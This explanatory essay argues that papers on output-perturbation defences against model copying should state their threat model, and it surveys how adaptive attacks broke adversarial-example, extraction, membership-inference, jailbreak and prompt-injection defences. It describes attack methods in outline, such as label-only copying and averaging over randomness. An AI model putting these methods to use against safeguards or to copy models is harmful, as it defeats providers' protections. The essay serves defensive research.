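# Stating the threat model in robustness claims for defences that perturb model outputs

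## What is an output perturbation defence, and what is a threat model?

An output perturbation defence changes what a machine-learning model returns, so that its outputs help an attacker less while staying useful to ordinary users. It may change the scores a classifier attaches to its answers, the text a language model writes, or the reasoning the model produces before answering. Most recent defences of this kind aim to prevent copying, in which an attacker trains a second model on the first model's outputs. Whether such a defence works depends on what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A threat model is a description of the attacker in these terms.

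### What outputs give away

Many companies that build large models keep the parameters (the numbers set by training that determine the model's behaviour) on their own machines. They sell access through an application programming interface, or API, which lets a customer's program send queries to the company's server and receive responses. The customer then has black-box access and sees only the inputs and outputs. Someone with white-box access also sees the parameters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, points out that black-box access comes in degrees. A customer may receive the probability of every possible answer or only the most probable answer, and the number of queries may be capped.

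An attacker can use such an interface for several purposes. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) separates attacks that copy what a model can do from attacks that recover its training data and attacks that target its prompts. Outputs can also help an attacker find inputs that fool the model, such as a malicious file that a malware scanner classifies as harmless. If the interface returns scores, the attacker can alter the file slightly, check which way the score moves, and repeat. An attacker who has copied the model can also search for such inputs on the copy, out of the provider's view, and then try them on the original, because inputs that fool one model often fool another trained for the same task.

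### Teacher, student and reasoning trace

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It began as an engineering technique, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to compress a large, slow model into a small one that needs little compute to run. Much of what the student learns comes from the probabilities the teacher assigns to wrong answers. For example, a good classifier shown a picture of a BMW assigns very little probability to "garbage truck" and far less to "carrot". These small probabilities carry information about how the classifier generalises.

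An experiment by Hinton and colleagues on handwritten digits illustrates how much one network can learn from another's scores. The large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller network with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's scores, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected a single bias term, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. Its only information about 3s had come from the probability of "3" that the large network assigned to other digits.

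With language models, the attacker usually gathers prompts, collects the teacher's text responses, and trains the student further on the pairs. If a response includes a reasoning trace (the intermediate steps a language model writes before its final answer), the student can learn how to break a problem down as well as what to answer. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for altering traces, since a competitor who trains on them can reproduce expensive capabilities with a fraction of the computing. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as calling transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data for distillers.

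Distillation attacks are already happening on a large scale, if Anthropic's account is right. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three rival laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some of the prompts that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished response. Anthropic made the attribution itself, using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners.

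### Three levels of defence

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences against distillation by the level at which they operate.

At the system level, the provider leaves the outputs unchanged and controls who gets them, and how many, through rate limits, account monitoring and terms of service. A single query from a copying campaign can look innocent, so *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats copying as a traffic-monitoring problem, where a weak signal accumulates over many requests. Account bans and usage caps are also system-level measures, and Anthropic included both among those it announced in October 2026.

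At the detection level, the provider plants a watermark, a statistical pattern in the text, and later looks for traces of it in a suspect model. The watermark may give the provider evidence of copying, but it does not prevent the copying.

Output perturbation makes the teacher's outputs less useful for training a student. The provider may change the teacher's choice of words as it writes, rewrite its reasoning traces afterwards, or retrain the teacher so that its ordinary responses make poor training material. Savani and colleagues set two aims for their method. A student trained on the altered outputs should do worse than one trained on normal outputs, and the altered outputs should still be probable under the unaltered teacher. These aims conflict. Random text, for example, would prevent copying but would also be useless to customers. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes this trade-off for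 all output perturbation defences, with stronger perturbations doing more harm to legitimate users.

The boundaries between the levels are not sharp. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, group watermark-like methods with output perturbation because both modify responses, then separate them by purpose. *Let Them Steal* classifies a scheme that slows the attacker by making each query take more computation as output perturbation. Strictly, neither a watermark nor this scheme is an output perturbation defence, because a watermark changes the output but isn't meant to spoil it as training data, and the scheme doesn't change the output.

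### The parts of a threat model

Carlini and colleagues use a threat model to state the conditions under which a defence is meant to be secure and what it guarantees under those conditions. They build it from the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For defences that alter outputs, it helps to split capabilities into access and resources, so the four parts are goals, knowledge, access and resources.

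The attacker's goal determines what counts as success, and attackers can copy a model for different reasons. Liu and colleagues copied a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by six methods, with 1,000 queries each, and measured the copies' accuracy on six tasks and how closely their text resembled the original's. The copy made by Model Leeching reached 61.05% accuracy, close to the best, but had the lowest resemblance score, 0.073. The QEDKS copy had the highest resemblance score, 0.349, and 59.10% accuracy. A defence that only made copies sound less like the original would hinder an attacker who wants an imitation, but not one who wants a model that solves problems well.

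Knowledge covers what the attacker knows about the model and, separately, about the defence. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes a range from white-box, where the attacker fully understands the model and its defences, to "no-box", where the attacker has no knowledge and no direct access. Access means how the attacker can interact with the model, whether through plain text only, text together with token probabilities, or an input field that lets the user set the first words of the response. Resources are queries, prompts, computing power and money.

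A robustness claim asserts that a defence limits an attacker's success, usually by a measured amount. That measurement holds only for the threat model under which it was made. For this reason, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models. For example, in October 2026 Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, this figure measured the fall in reasoning tokens extracted (a token is a word or piece of a word). It is good evidence about distillers who target Claude's reasoning, but the count would not include a distiller who trained only on final answers.

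An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. A defence can stop every existing attack and still fail against a new one designed to exploit its weakness. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks in models that predict how an environment will behave, states that testing a fixed attack against a fixed defence cannot support a claim of robustness to an attacker who knows the defence or can keep trying.

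### Stating, choosing and testing

Discussions of threat models often conflate three demands on a defence's author. The author should specify the attacker, so that readers know which attacker the robustness claim is about; choose a realistic attacker, one who resembles the people the deployed system will face; and test the defence against the strongest attack that attacker could mount.

A paper can meet one of these demands and miss the others. It might state clearly that its attacker sends each prompt once, trains on the raw responses, and does not know that a defence exists. That is a poor choice of attacker by the standard of Carlini and colleagues, who regard success against an attacker unaware of the defence as a bare minimum with no bearing on later attacks. Another paper might specify a well-informed attacker with a realistic budget but test the defence only against old attacks with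 their default settings. Researchers tuned those settings against earlier defences, so an attack may fail more because it was not tuned to the new defence than because that defence is strong.

The demands also differ in how much work they take. Stating the attacker takes a paragraph. Choosing one requires evidence about what real attackers want and what resources they have. Testing requires computing power and ingenuity, and it has no natural end because failed attacks never prove that the next one will fail. A minimum reporting standard, a short list of facts that every paper of a given kind must state, can ensure that papers state the attacker. It affects the choice of attacker and the testing only indirectly, by giving readers something definite to object to.

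### An invented example

In this invented example, a provider sells access to a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into finches, sparrows and wrens. For one photograph, the classifier computes scores of 0.60 for finch, 0.30 for sparrow and 0.10 for wren, but the provider's defence returns 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 instead. The defence alters the scores for other photographs similarly and never changes which species scores highest.

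The defence works against one attacker, who trains a student on the returned scores. The true lead of finch over sparrow is 0.30, but the student learns a lead of 0.05, and the rest of its training data contains similar errors. Even a student that reproduces the returned scores almost perfectly will label some finches as sparrows, because a slight misfit can reverse such a small lead.

Another attacker ignores the scores and keeps only the top label. The defence leaves that label unchanged for the finch and every other photograph, so the attacker's training set is identical with or without the defence, and the student is unaffected. We therefore can't say whether "this defence reduces copying" is true without specifying the attacker, because it is true for the attacker who uses scores and false for the one who uses labels.

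The attacker's knowledge and query limit also matter. If the provider applies one fixed, reversible rule to every response, an attacker who knows the rule can undo it and recover the 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. An attacker who knows only that the scores are unreliable can train on labels instead. Hinton and colleagues found that full scores can carry much more information per example than labels alone, so this attacker may need more queries to train an equally good student. The defence might therefore still work if the provider tightly limits queries. For attackers who want to find inputs that fool the classifier, Carlini and colleagues describe some attacks that rely on the model's scores and others that need only its top label but many more queries.

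Liu and colleagues found a real parallel in language models when they tested antidistillation sampling, which shifts the teacher's choice of tokens towards those estimated to harm a student. They trained students by several methods on 1,000 queries each. The defence hindered the student trained with QEDKS, which expands a few starting questions into many through templates and follow-ups. It had little effect on SeqKD, which trains directly on the responses, or on SODA, which turns teacher and student responses into pairs of preferred and rejected answers. These results come from one teacher-student pair, and the ranking might differ with other models. Still, a reader who saw only the QEDKS result would think much better of the defence than one who saw only the SeqKD result.

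In June 2026 Libon and colleagues, a group of five at ETH Zurich, proposed a minimum reporting standard for research on output perturbation defences. Under this standard, researchers would state an explicit threat model, given as a query budget, a data budget and a description of the interface. They made the proposal in a paper for the Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul.

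## Why does adversarial machine learning ask authors to state a threat model?

The requirement to state a threat model grew out of repeated failures of defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes more than a decade in which researchers proposed defences and others broke them with adaptive attacks. In an early case, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded all ten of the detection methods they examined. Libon and colleagues want to extend the requirement to defences that perturb model outputs.

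A typical attack on an image classifier starts from a photograph x that the classifier labels correctly. The attacker looks for an image x′ within a small distance ε of x that the classifier labels wrongly. Researchers measure this distance with a norm, such as ℓ∞, which gives the largest change to any single pixel. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, a bound of ε = 0.031 lets the attacker shift each pixel by about 8 levels out of 256, and the two images look the same to a person.

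An attacker with white-box access finds x′ using the gradient, which gives the direction of change that increases the classifier's error fastest. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε, and repeats, sometimes thousands of times.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

A defence can make this procedure fail without making the classifier more robust. If the gradient is missing or misleading, the attacker's steps may not find the images that fool the classifier, but those images still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this effect "obfuscated gradients" and identified three causes. A defence may contain an operation with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so that a gradient computed on one run is wrong for the next. Or it may process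 the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large.

They also found a way round each. For operations such as rounding, the attacker runs the defended model as normal but substitutes a smooth approximation of the operation when computing the gradient. For randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. For very long computations, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of a different variable whose gradient does not vanish or explode.

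One defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes in jumps as brightness rises, so it has no useful gradient. Its reported accuracy under attack was 50% at ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Athalye and colleagues attacked it using a smooth approximation of the encoding and reduced the accuracy to 0%.

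"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" proposed another defence, which resized and padded each image at random. It dismissed an attack over a wider range of random choices as "computationally impossible". The strongest attack in the paper left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0% by averaging over the randomness.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences. Each paper argued that its defence worked against an attacker with white-box access, though none offered a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly. They could not refute the claims for the other two, which both used adversarial training. This method trains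 the classifier on adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. The claims for these two defences were more modest. The better-known one kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031.

Athalye and colleagues kept each attack within the threat model of the defence it targeted, so they could say that the published claims were wrong. Fooling a classifier is often easy if the attacker may make larger changes than the threat model allows, but doing so wouldn't contradict a claim about small changes.

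Athalye and colleagues asked authors to make "specific, testable" claims. Their example claim gives an accuracy (90%), a norm (ℓ∞), a bound (ε = 0.031) and the attacker's access (full white-box). Another researcher can build an attack that obeys those terms and see whether accuracy falls below 90%. If the claim leaves out the attacker's access, its author can answer any successful attack by saying that the attacker knew too much. Something similar happened with a defence that rebuilt images from patches of clean ones. Its developers told Athalye and colleagues that it might be stronger against an attacker who lacked complete information about the rebuilding. That may be true, but it is a weaker claim than white-box robustness.

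Labels such as "white-box" and "grey-box" are ambiguous because authors use them differently. Athalye and colleagues preferred to list what the attacker knows: the model's architecture and weights, its training algorithm and data, and any randomness it uses when running. If the weights are secret, the author should also say whether the attacker can send queries and what the model returns. Athalye and colleagues rejected artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. In their view, a defence that lengthens an attack from one second to ten has not made the model more robust.

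### Why a missing threat model counts as a severe flaw

Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into a checklist in their 2019 guide. They put the threat model among the items whose neglect can invalidate every robustness claim in a paper, because a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. If an author writes only that a classifier "resists adversarial examples", readers may take this to cover every possible attacker, and anyone could then refute it by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. But if the author can decide afterwards which attackers count, the claim becomes impossible to refute.

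In the guide's threat model, the attacker's goal might be to make the classifier output any wrong label, or one particular wrong label. The attacker's capabilities need limits, because an attacker without limits could alter the classifier's weights directly. The guide tells authors to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, after an 1883 treatise by Auguste Kerckhoffs.

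A defender may still keep a small secret, as cryptographers do with keys, if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. One of the guide's examples fails this test because the defence adds the same random numbers to the model's output every time. An attacker can find those numbers by subtracting the output they expected from the one they received. The fixed rule in the invented bird classifier has a similar weakness.

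Stating a threat model also protects authors from refutations of claims they did not make. If a defence paper claims robustness to changes of up to 1.5 in the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes), an attack paper must stay within that limit to refute the claim. A successful attack under some other norm is useful research, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as a break, because the defence paper never claimed robustness to it.

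Carlini and colleagues did not think a checklist could certify a defence. They called the items "neither necessary nor sufficient", expected some useless defences to satisfy all of them, and noted that some of the strongest defences then known failed to satisfy every item.

### A clear statement about the wrong attacker

A precise threat model can still describe an attacker who doesn't exist. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this criticism of the literature on small perturbations in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found that well over fifty papers used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a small bound. They often had to infer these rules from the experiments because the papers didn't state them clearly. Many of the papers justified their work as security research, but Gilmer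 and colleagues could not find a compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable.

A common motivating example was a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. But someone who wants cars to miss the sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Spammers likewise create whatever image gets their advertisement past the filter, rather than making small changes to a random image.

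Gilmer and colleagues also tested how much the choice of rules mattered. They took the best defence then available for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Many researchers had tried and failed to break it within its stated bound, an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues dropped the bound and required only that a person could still read the digit, much as someone evading a filter for prohibited pictures needs the picture to remain recognisable. When they changed background pixels freely, the defence's robustness was 0%. Another attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It needed no access to the model's weights or training data, and typically found an error within about six queries.

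The robustness claim for the MNIST defence had not been disproved, since it applied only within the bound. But a buyer who wanted to block prohibited pictures would have learned almost nothing from it.

Carlini and colleagues conceded much of this a year later. They described the small-perturbation model as highly limited and a poor match for real threats, but defended it as a starting point, because a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. That justifies using the model to expose weak defences, but not claiming that a defence is secure in the real world because it passes the test. Gilmer and colleagues report that Ian Goodfellow, who worked on both papers, had helped to introduce the small-perturbation problem as a toy problem, hoping that its solutions would carry over to harder ones. The best solutions optimised the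 toy measure directly and did not seem to carry over.

The two papers also differ on how much the attacker should be assumed to know. Carlini and colleagues want authors to assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. Gilmer and colleagues accept that secure systems should depend on few secrets, but warn that assuming an all-knowing attacker can make an analysis too pessimistic. For instance, if a social media site bans users at their first prohibited upload, it is reasonable to assume that an attacker gets very few queries. The same concern is relevant to any model behind an API with a query cap.

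### Better testing, and thirteen more failures

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and attacked each one under the threat model its authors had claimed. All the claims were for white-box robustness within a stated norm. Almost all the authors had tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences. In most cases the defended classifier was no more accurate under attack than an ordinary one.

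They needed no new techniques. The usual problem was that authors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

One of the thirteen defences, for example, screened each image with two checks. The classifier's label had to stay the same when random noise was added, and the image had to lie close to the boundary with another class. Its designers assumed that no adversarial example would pass both. Tramèr and colleagues made an adversarial example that the classifier labelled with high confidence, then moved it gradually towards the original photograph until it passed both checks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the checks detected none of the altered images. They also found that the defence's code for a standard attack left out a step, which had weakened both the designers' test and the defence itself.

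Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen papers to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen defences is not an estimate of how many published defences fail. However, they reported every defence they had initially selected, and the researchers who proposed the defences confirmed the results for twelve of the thirteen.

According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, but its protection does not carry over from one threat model to another, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Certified defences have a mathematical guarantee, usually for changes smaller than a person could notice. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) says the stricter standard has greatly reduced the number of poor defences that attract attention, but gives no figures.

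Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate this kind of testing, since each defence needs an attack designed for it. That became less certain once language models could write and run code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) tested how well such models could attack published defences. Its purpose-built agent broke 13% of the real ones, and a stronger model broke 21%. Later models may do better.

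### The same mistake with language models

Researchers who moved on to language models did not keep these habits. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce material its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in text the model reads, such as an email or a web page. For most of the twelve defences, the original papers had reported that attacks almost never worked. Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

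All their attacks worked by trying an input, scoring the result and revising the input. Sometimes a program did the revising. They also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a subset of the defences, they compared the automated search with the human competitors. The search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the competitors, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

The original evaluations mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose attack programs that had little computing power and were not adapted to the defence. Attacks from a fixed list reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% in the same setting. They judged that adaptive testing of language-model defences had become worse than testing of image defences a decade earlier.

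The results of Nasr and colleagues contradict the original claims less directly than those of 2018 and 2020 did. They followed the original test procedures, but they assumed an attacker with ample computing power, and for defences that screen text with a separate detector, they let the automated attacker see the detector's confidence score. An author could object that a real attacker would not see that score, but whether that objection is fair depends on what the author's paper said about access. Their attack on MELON, a defence that relies partly on a prompt the attacker is not supposed to know, succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of the defence and still succeeded 76% of the time without it.

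Adaptive attacks do not defeat every recent defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a defence for which attack success stayed low under an adaptive attack, at 2.6% compared with 4.2% before, but the result is preliminary and comes from a sample of three.

None of these studies compares defences published with a stated threat model against defences published without one, so we can't use them to measure how much the statement affects the quality of a defence. They do show that it lets other researchers test a claim. The defences broken in 2018 and 2020 had a stated norm, bound and level of access, so other researchers could show that the claims were false, and almost all the researchers whose defences were broken in the 2020 study accepted the result. Those defences failed despite their stated threat models because their authors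 had not searched hard enough for an attack within the limits they had set. Researchers on language models repeated the mistake despite published guidance, which suggests that the requirement is hard to enforce. Nearly all of this evidence comes from an overlapping group of researchers, and Carlini co-wrote every study that broke published defences. That matters less than it might, since anyone can check a working attack, and Tramèr and colleagues released the code for all of theirs.

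## What happened to earlier defences that altered classifiers' scores?

Researchers began altering the scores of image classifiers in about 2018, years before anyone tried altering the outputs of language models. They did it to stop attackers copying the classifier, to hide which records its developer had used for training, and to hinder searches for adversarial examples. The papers usually described an attacker, and the defences often worked against that attacker. The conclusions changed when someone altered one assumption, most often by letting the attacker ignore the scores and use only the labels. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used small classifiers, but a 2025 study found that the main weakness remains.

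### Copying a classifier

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, proposed an early defence called reverse sigmoid. If the classifier gives class j a score of y_j, the defence returns

α · [ y_j − β · ( s(γ · s⁻¹(y_j)) − ½ ) ]

Here s is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and s⁻¹ is its inverse. The provider sets β and γ to control the strength and shape of the change, and α rescales the scores so that they sum to 1. The curve changes direction, so a very unlikely class and a moderately unlikely one can receive the same returned score. An attacker who knows the formula still can't tell which original score produced it. The defence rarely changes the top label.

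Lee and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the classifier's architecture, held a limited number of unlabelled images, could send a fixed number of queries, and had unlimited computing power for training. On CIFAR-10, with 19,200 queries and no defence, the attacker's copy agreed with the original on 82% of test images. The reverse sigmoid defence cut agreement to 40%. Lee and colleagues then tested four attackers who knew about the defence. The first built the same formula into the copy and reached 10% agreement. The second changed how the copy measured its errors during training and reached 18%. The third trained a small network to undo the perturbation and reached 22%. The fourth ignored the scores, trained on the top labels, and reached 78%.

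That last result follows from the design because, as with the invented bird classifier, a defence that keeps every top label doesn't affect an attacker who trains on labels. It therefore can't protect the classifier any better than returning only labels would. Unlike returning only labels, though, it gives honest customers some information about the classifier's confidence.

Lee and colleagues acknowledged that a label-only attack works against any defence that keeps the top label, and they presented their defence as a way to force attackers to use it. On CIFAR-10, the label-only attacker needed 19,200 queries to match what an attacker with clean scores achieved with 4,800. The paper also claims a slowdown of up to 64 times in queries, but the MNIST experiment behind that figure gave every attacker 50,000 queries and varied the number of distinct images, so it measured how much more data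 attackers needed.

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, argued that defences which keep the top label do little to prevent copying. They trained copies on labels alone to approximate a defence that withholds everything else. Their strongest attack lost only 0.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but up to 23.4% on CUB200, which contains photographs of 200 bird species. Withholding scores therefore reduces the copy's accuracy more when there are many classes.

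Prediction poisoning can change the label. The attacker's model, or student, learns in small steps, each in a direction computed from the teacher's scores. For every query, the defence looks for altered scores that turn this step as far as possible from the direction the original scores would give. The defender can't see the attacker's student, so the defence uses a proxy student to calculate the step. A network with random, untrained weights worked best as the proxy.

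To protect honest customers, the defence limits the ℓ1 distance between the clean scores y and the returned scores ỹ. This is the sum of the absolute changes across all classes:

|ỹ₁ − y₁| + |ỹ₂ − y₂| + … + |ỹ_K − y_K| ≤ ε

In the bird example, the defence turned 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 into 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. The changes of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 add up to a distance of 0.30. The largest possible distance is 2, when all the probability moves from one class to another.

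The bound also determines whether the top label can change. The smallest change that closes the gap between the top two classes moves probability from the first to the second, and closing a gap of 0.30 this way uses an ℓ1 distance of 0.30. With ε = 0.30, the defence could bring finch and sparrow level at 0.45 each, and with any larger ε it could put sparrow ahead. With a small ε, the defence can therefore change the top label only when the top two scores are close, and this applies to customers' queries as well as attackers'.

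Orekondy and colleagues tested their defence against four existing attacks with 50,000 queries each, mostly at the attacks' default settings, and also considered countermeasures. On MNIST, the defence reduced the accuracy of the copies by 30 to 53%, while the defended classifier lost 1 to 2%. In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) increased the perturbation until the defended classifier's own accuracy fell to zero, but copies on two datasets still reached close to 50% accuracy. They attributed this to the altered scores remaining correlated with the true ones.

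Kariyappa and Qureshi's alternative, adaptive misinformation, treats queries differently depending on how familiar they look. It returns the normal answer if the classifier's highest score for an image is above a threshold, and otherwise uses a second model trained to be wrong. An honest customer of a flower classifier should mostly send images of flowers, and the classifier should be confident about them. The defence assumes that an attacker has few suitable images and has to send something else.

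For the flower classifier, the attacker sent general photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The attacker's copy reached 14.3% accuracy under adaptive misinformation and 63.6% under prediction poisoning, while the defended classifier's accuracy was about 91% in both cases. Training on labels alone did not overcome adaptive misinformation, because it gives wrong labels to unfamiliar images. Kariyappa and Qureshi also considered an attacker who keeps only the confident answers, which are more likely to be genuine. They argued that this attacker would need many more queries and that the provider could disguise the difference in confidence, but they tested neither claim.

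An attacker who has suitable images is a more serious problem for this defence. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) tested it against "knowledge-limited" attackers, whose images show different things from the classifier's training data, and "distribution-aware" attackers, whose images show the same kinds of things. The tests compared it with the paper's own defence, GRAD², on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The figures below are the copy's error rates at an average ℓ1 distance of 0.5.

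| Attacker | No defence | Adaptive misinformation | GRAD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-limited | 44.5% | 61.2% | 56.8% |
| Distribution-aware | 35.5% | 41.8% | 44.1% |

Adaptive misinformation does better than GRAD² in the first row but worse in the second. On CUB200, however, it did better than GRAD² at several settings even against distribution-aware attackers.

The same study shows that how strong a defence appears depends on how usefulness to customers is defined. Reverse sigmoid looks excellent if the only requirement is that labels stay correct, but when Mazeika and colleagues held its average ℓ1 distance to 0.5, it raised a distribution-aware attacker's error on CIFAR-10 only from 9.0% to 9.3%.

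GRAD² uses gradient redirection, which pushes the student in a direction the defender chooses. The defence calculates how far a little extra probability on each class would push a proxy student in that direction. It then moves up to ε/2 of probability from the least effective classes to the most effective one. With ε = 0.20 in the bird example, it might move 0.10 from finch to wren. Mazeika and colleagues proved that this greedy procedure gives the largest possible push on the proxy within the bound. The proof does not extend to the attacker's real student, although the effect carried over in their experiments.

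GRAD² also assumes that the defender has all of the attacker's queries at once. Mazeika and colleagues made this assumption for simplicity and trained the proxy on those queries. A live service has to answer early queries before later ones arrive, so it would need to keep retraining the proxy, as they noted.

They also tried the label-only attack. It gave the attacker a worse copy when the perturbation was mild, but the copy kept its accuracy better as the perturbation grew stronger. However, they tested it only with knowledge-limited attackers, even though they had argued that it is more important to defend against distribution-aware attackers.

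In 2025, attackers who saw only labels could still copy classifiers closely. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, trained copies of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, in 180 configurations for each, using only the labels the classifiers returned. With 45,000 queries to one classifier, a copy trained on the classifier's original images agreed with it on 93.4% of test images. Agreement was 89.6% with similar images from another collection and 77.3% with artificial images from an image generator. When the attacker chose the artificial images more carefully, agreement was 78.6% with 10,000 queries. Earlier attacks with artificial images had usually needed millions of queries.

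Oliynyk and colleagues concluded that no current preventive defence can stop label-only copying of image classifiers, but they tested only two defences. These alter about 1% of labels, and in most cases the copies lost no more than 1% in accuracy. They did not test prediction poisoning or GRAD², reasoning that output perturbation defences against copying assume an attacker who receives scores. They set the 1% limit by judging what customers would accept, and a provider willing to return more wrong labels might get more protection. They had already complained in their 2022 survey, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, that no work compared defences against copying comprehensively.

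Scores still help attackers. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers, and every one that compared scores with labels found that scores gave better copies. A defence that makes scores useless can therefore make copying harder, but this is a weaker claim than saying it prevents copying.

### Hiding the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This can reveal private information, such as a person's cancer diagnosis if a hospital trained the model only on cancer patients. Classifiers tend to be more confident about examples they saw in training, so the usual attack is to submit the record and guess "member" if the top score is high.

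MemGuard, which Jia and colleagues published in 2019, alters the scores so that members and non-members look alike, without changing the predicted label. The attackers in its evaluation used the scores and had tuned their methods on models without MemGuard.

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) presents a better attack that uses less information, only the classifier's predicted labels. The attacker submits many slightly altered versions of a record and counts how often the label stays the same, which in effect reconstructs the hidden confidence. Labels tend to be more stable around examples the classifier was trained on, so a stable label suggests that the record was in the training data.

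The tests covered several datasets, including Texas hospital records, shopping records and location data. Half the records in each test were members of the training set, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The label-only attack used 10,000 queries.

| Dataset | Score attack, no defence | Score attack, MemGuard | Label-only attack, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchase | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
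| Location | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |

The label-only attack's results were the same with and without MemGuard. The attack also falls within MemGuard's threat model, since anyone who receives the scores can read the label from them. Choquette-Choo and colleagues therefore regarded it as refuting MemGuard's security claim.

A much simpler attack would have exposed the problem. It guesses "member" whenever the classifier labels the record correctly, which takes one query and knowledge of the true label. It is right about members as often as the classifier is right on its training data, and right about non-members as often as the classifier is wrong on new data. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is

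½ + ½ · (training accuracy − test accuracy)

The baseline attack's accuracy on the Texas data was 73.9%, which means the classifier was about 48 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data. MemGuard changes no labels, so it can't affect this attack. The score attack's 50% result showed that the attack had stopped working, but the information it was meant to extract was still there. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommended comparing score attacks with this baseline. If a score attack does much worse, the defence is probably only masking the scores.

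They also tested adversarial regularisation, which changes the classifier's training instead of its outputs. It did better, keeping label-only attacks to within 3 percentage points of the simple baseline, though that baseline remained well above chance. Leakage fell consistently only with strong regularisation, a penalty that stops a model fitting its training data too closely, and with differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the result. Both made the classifier less accurate.

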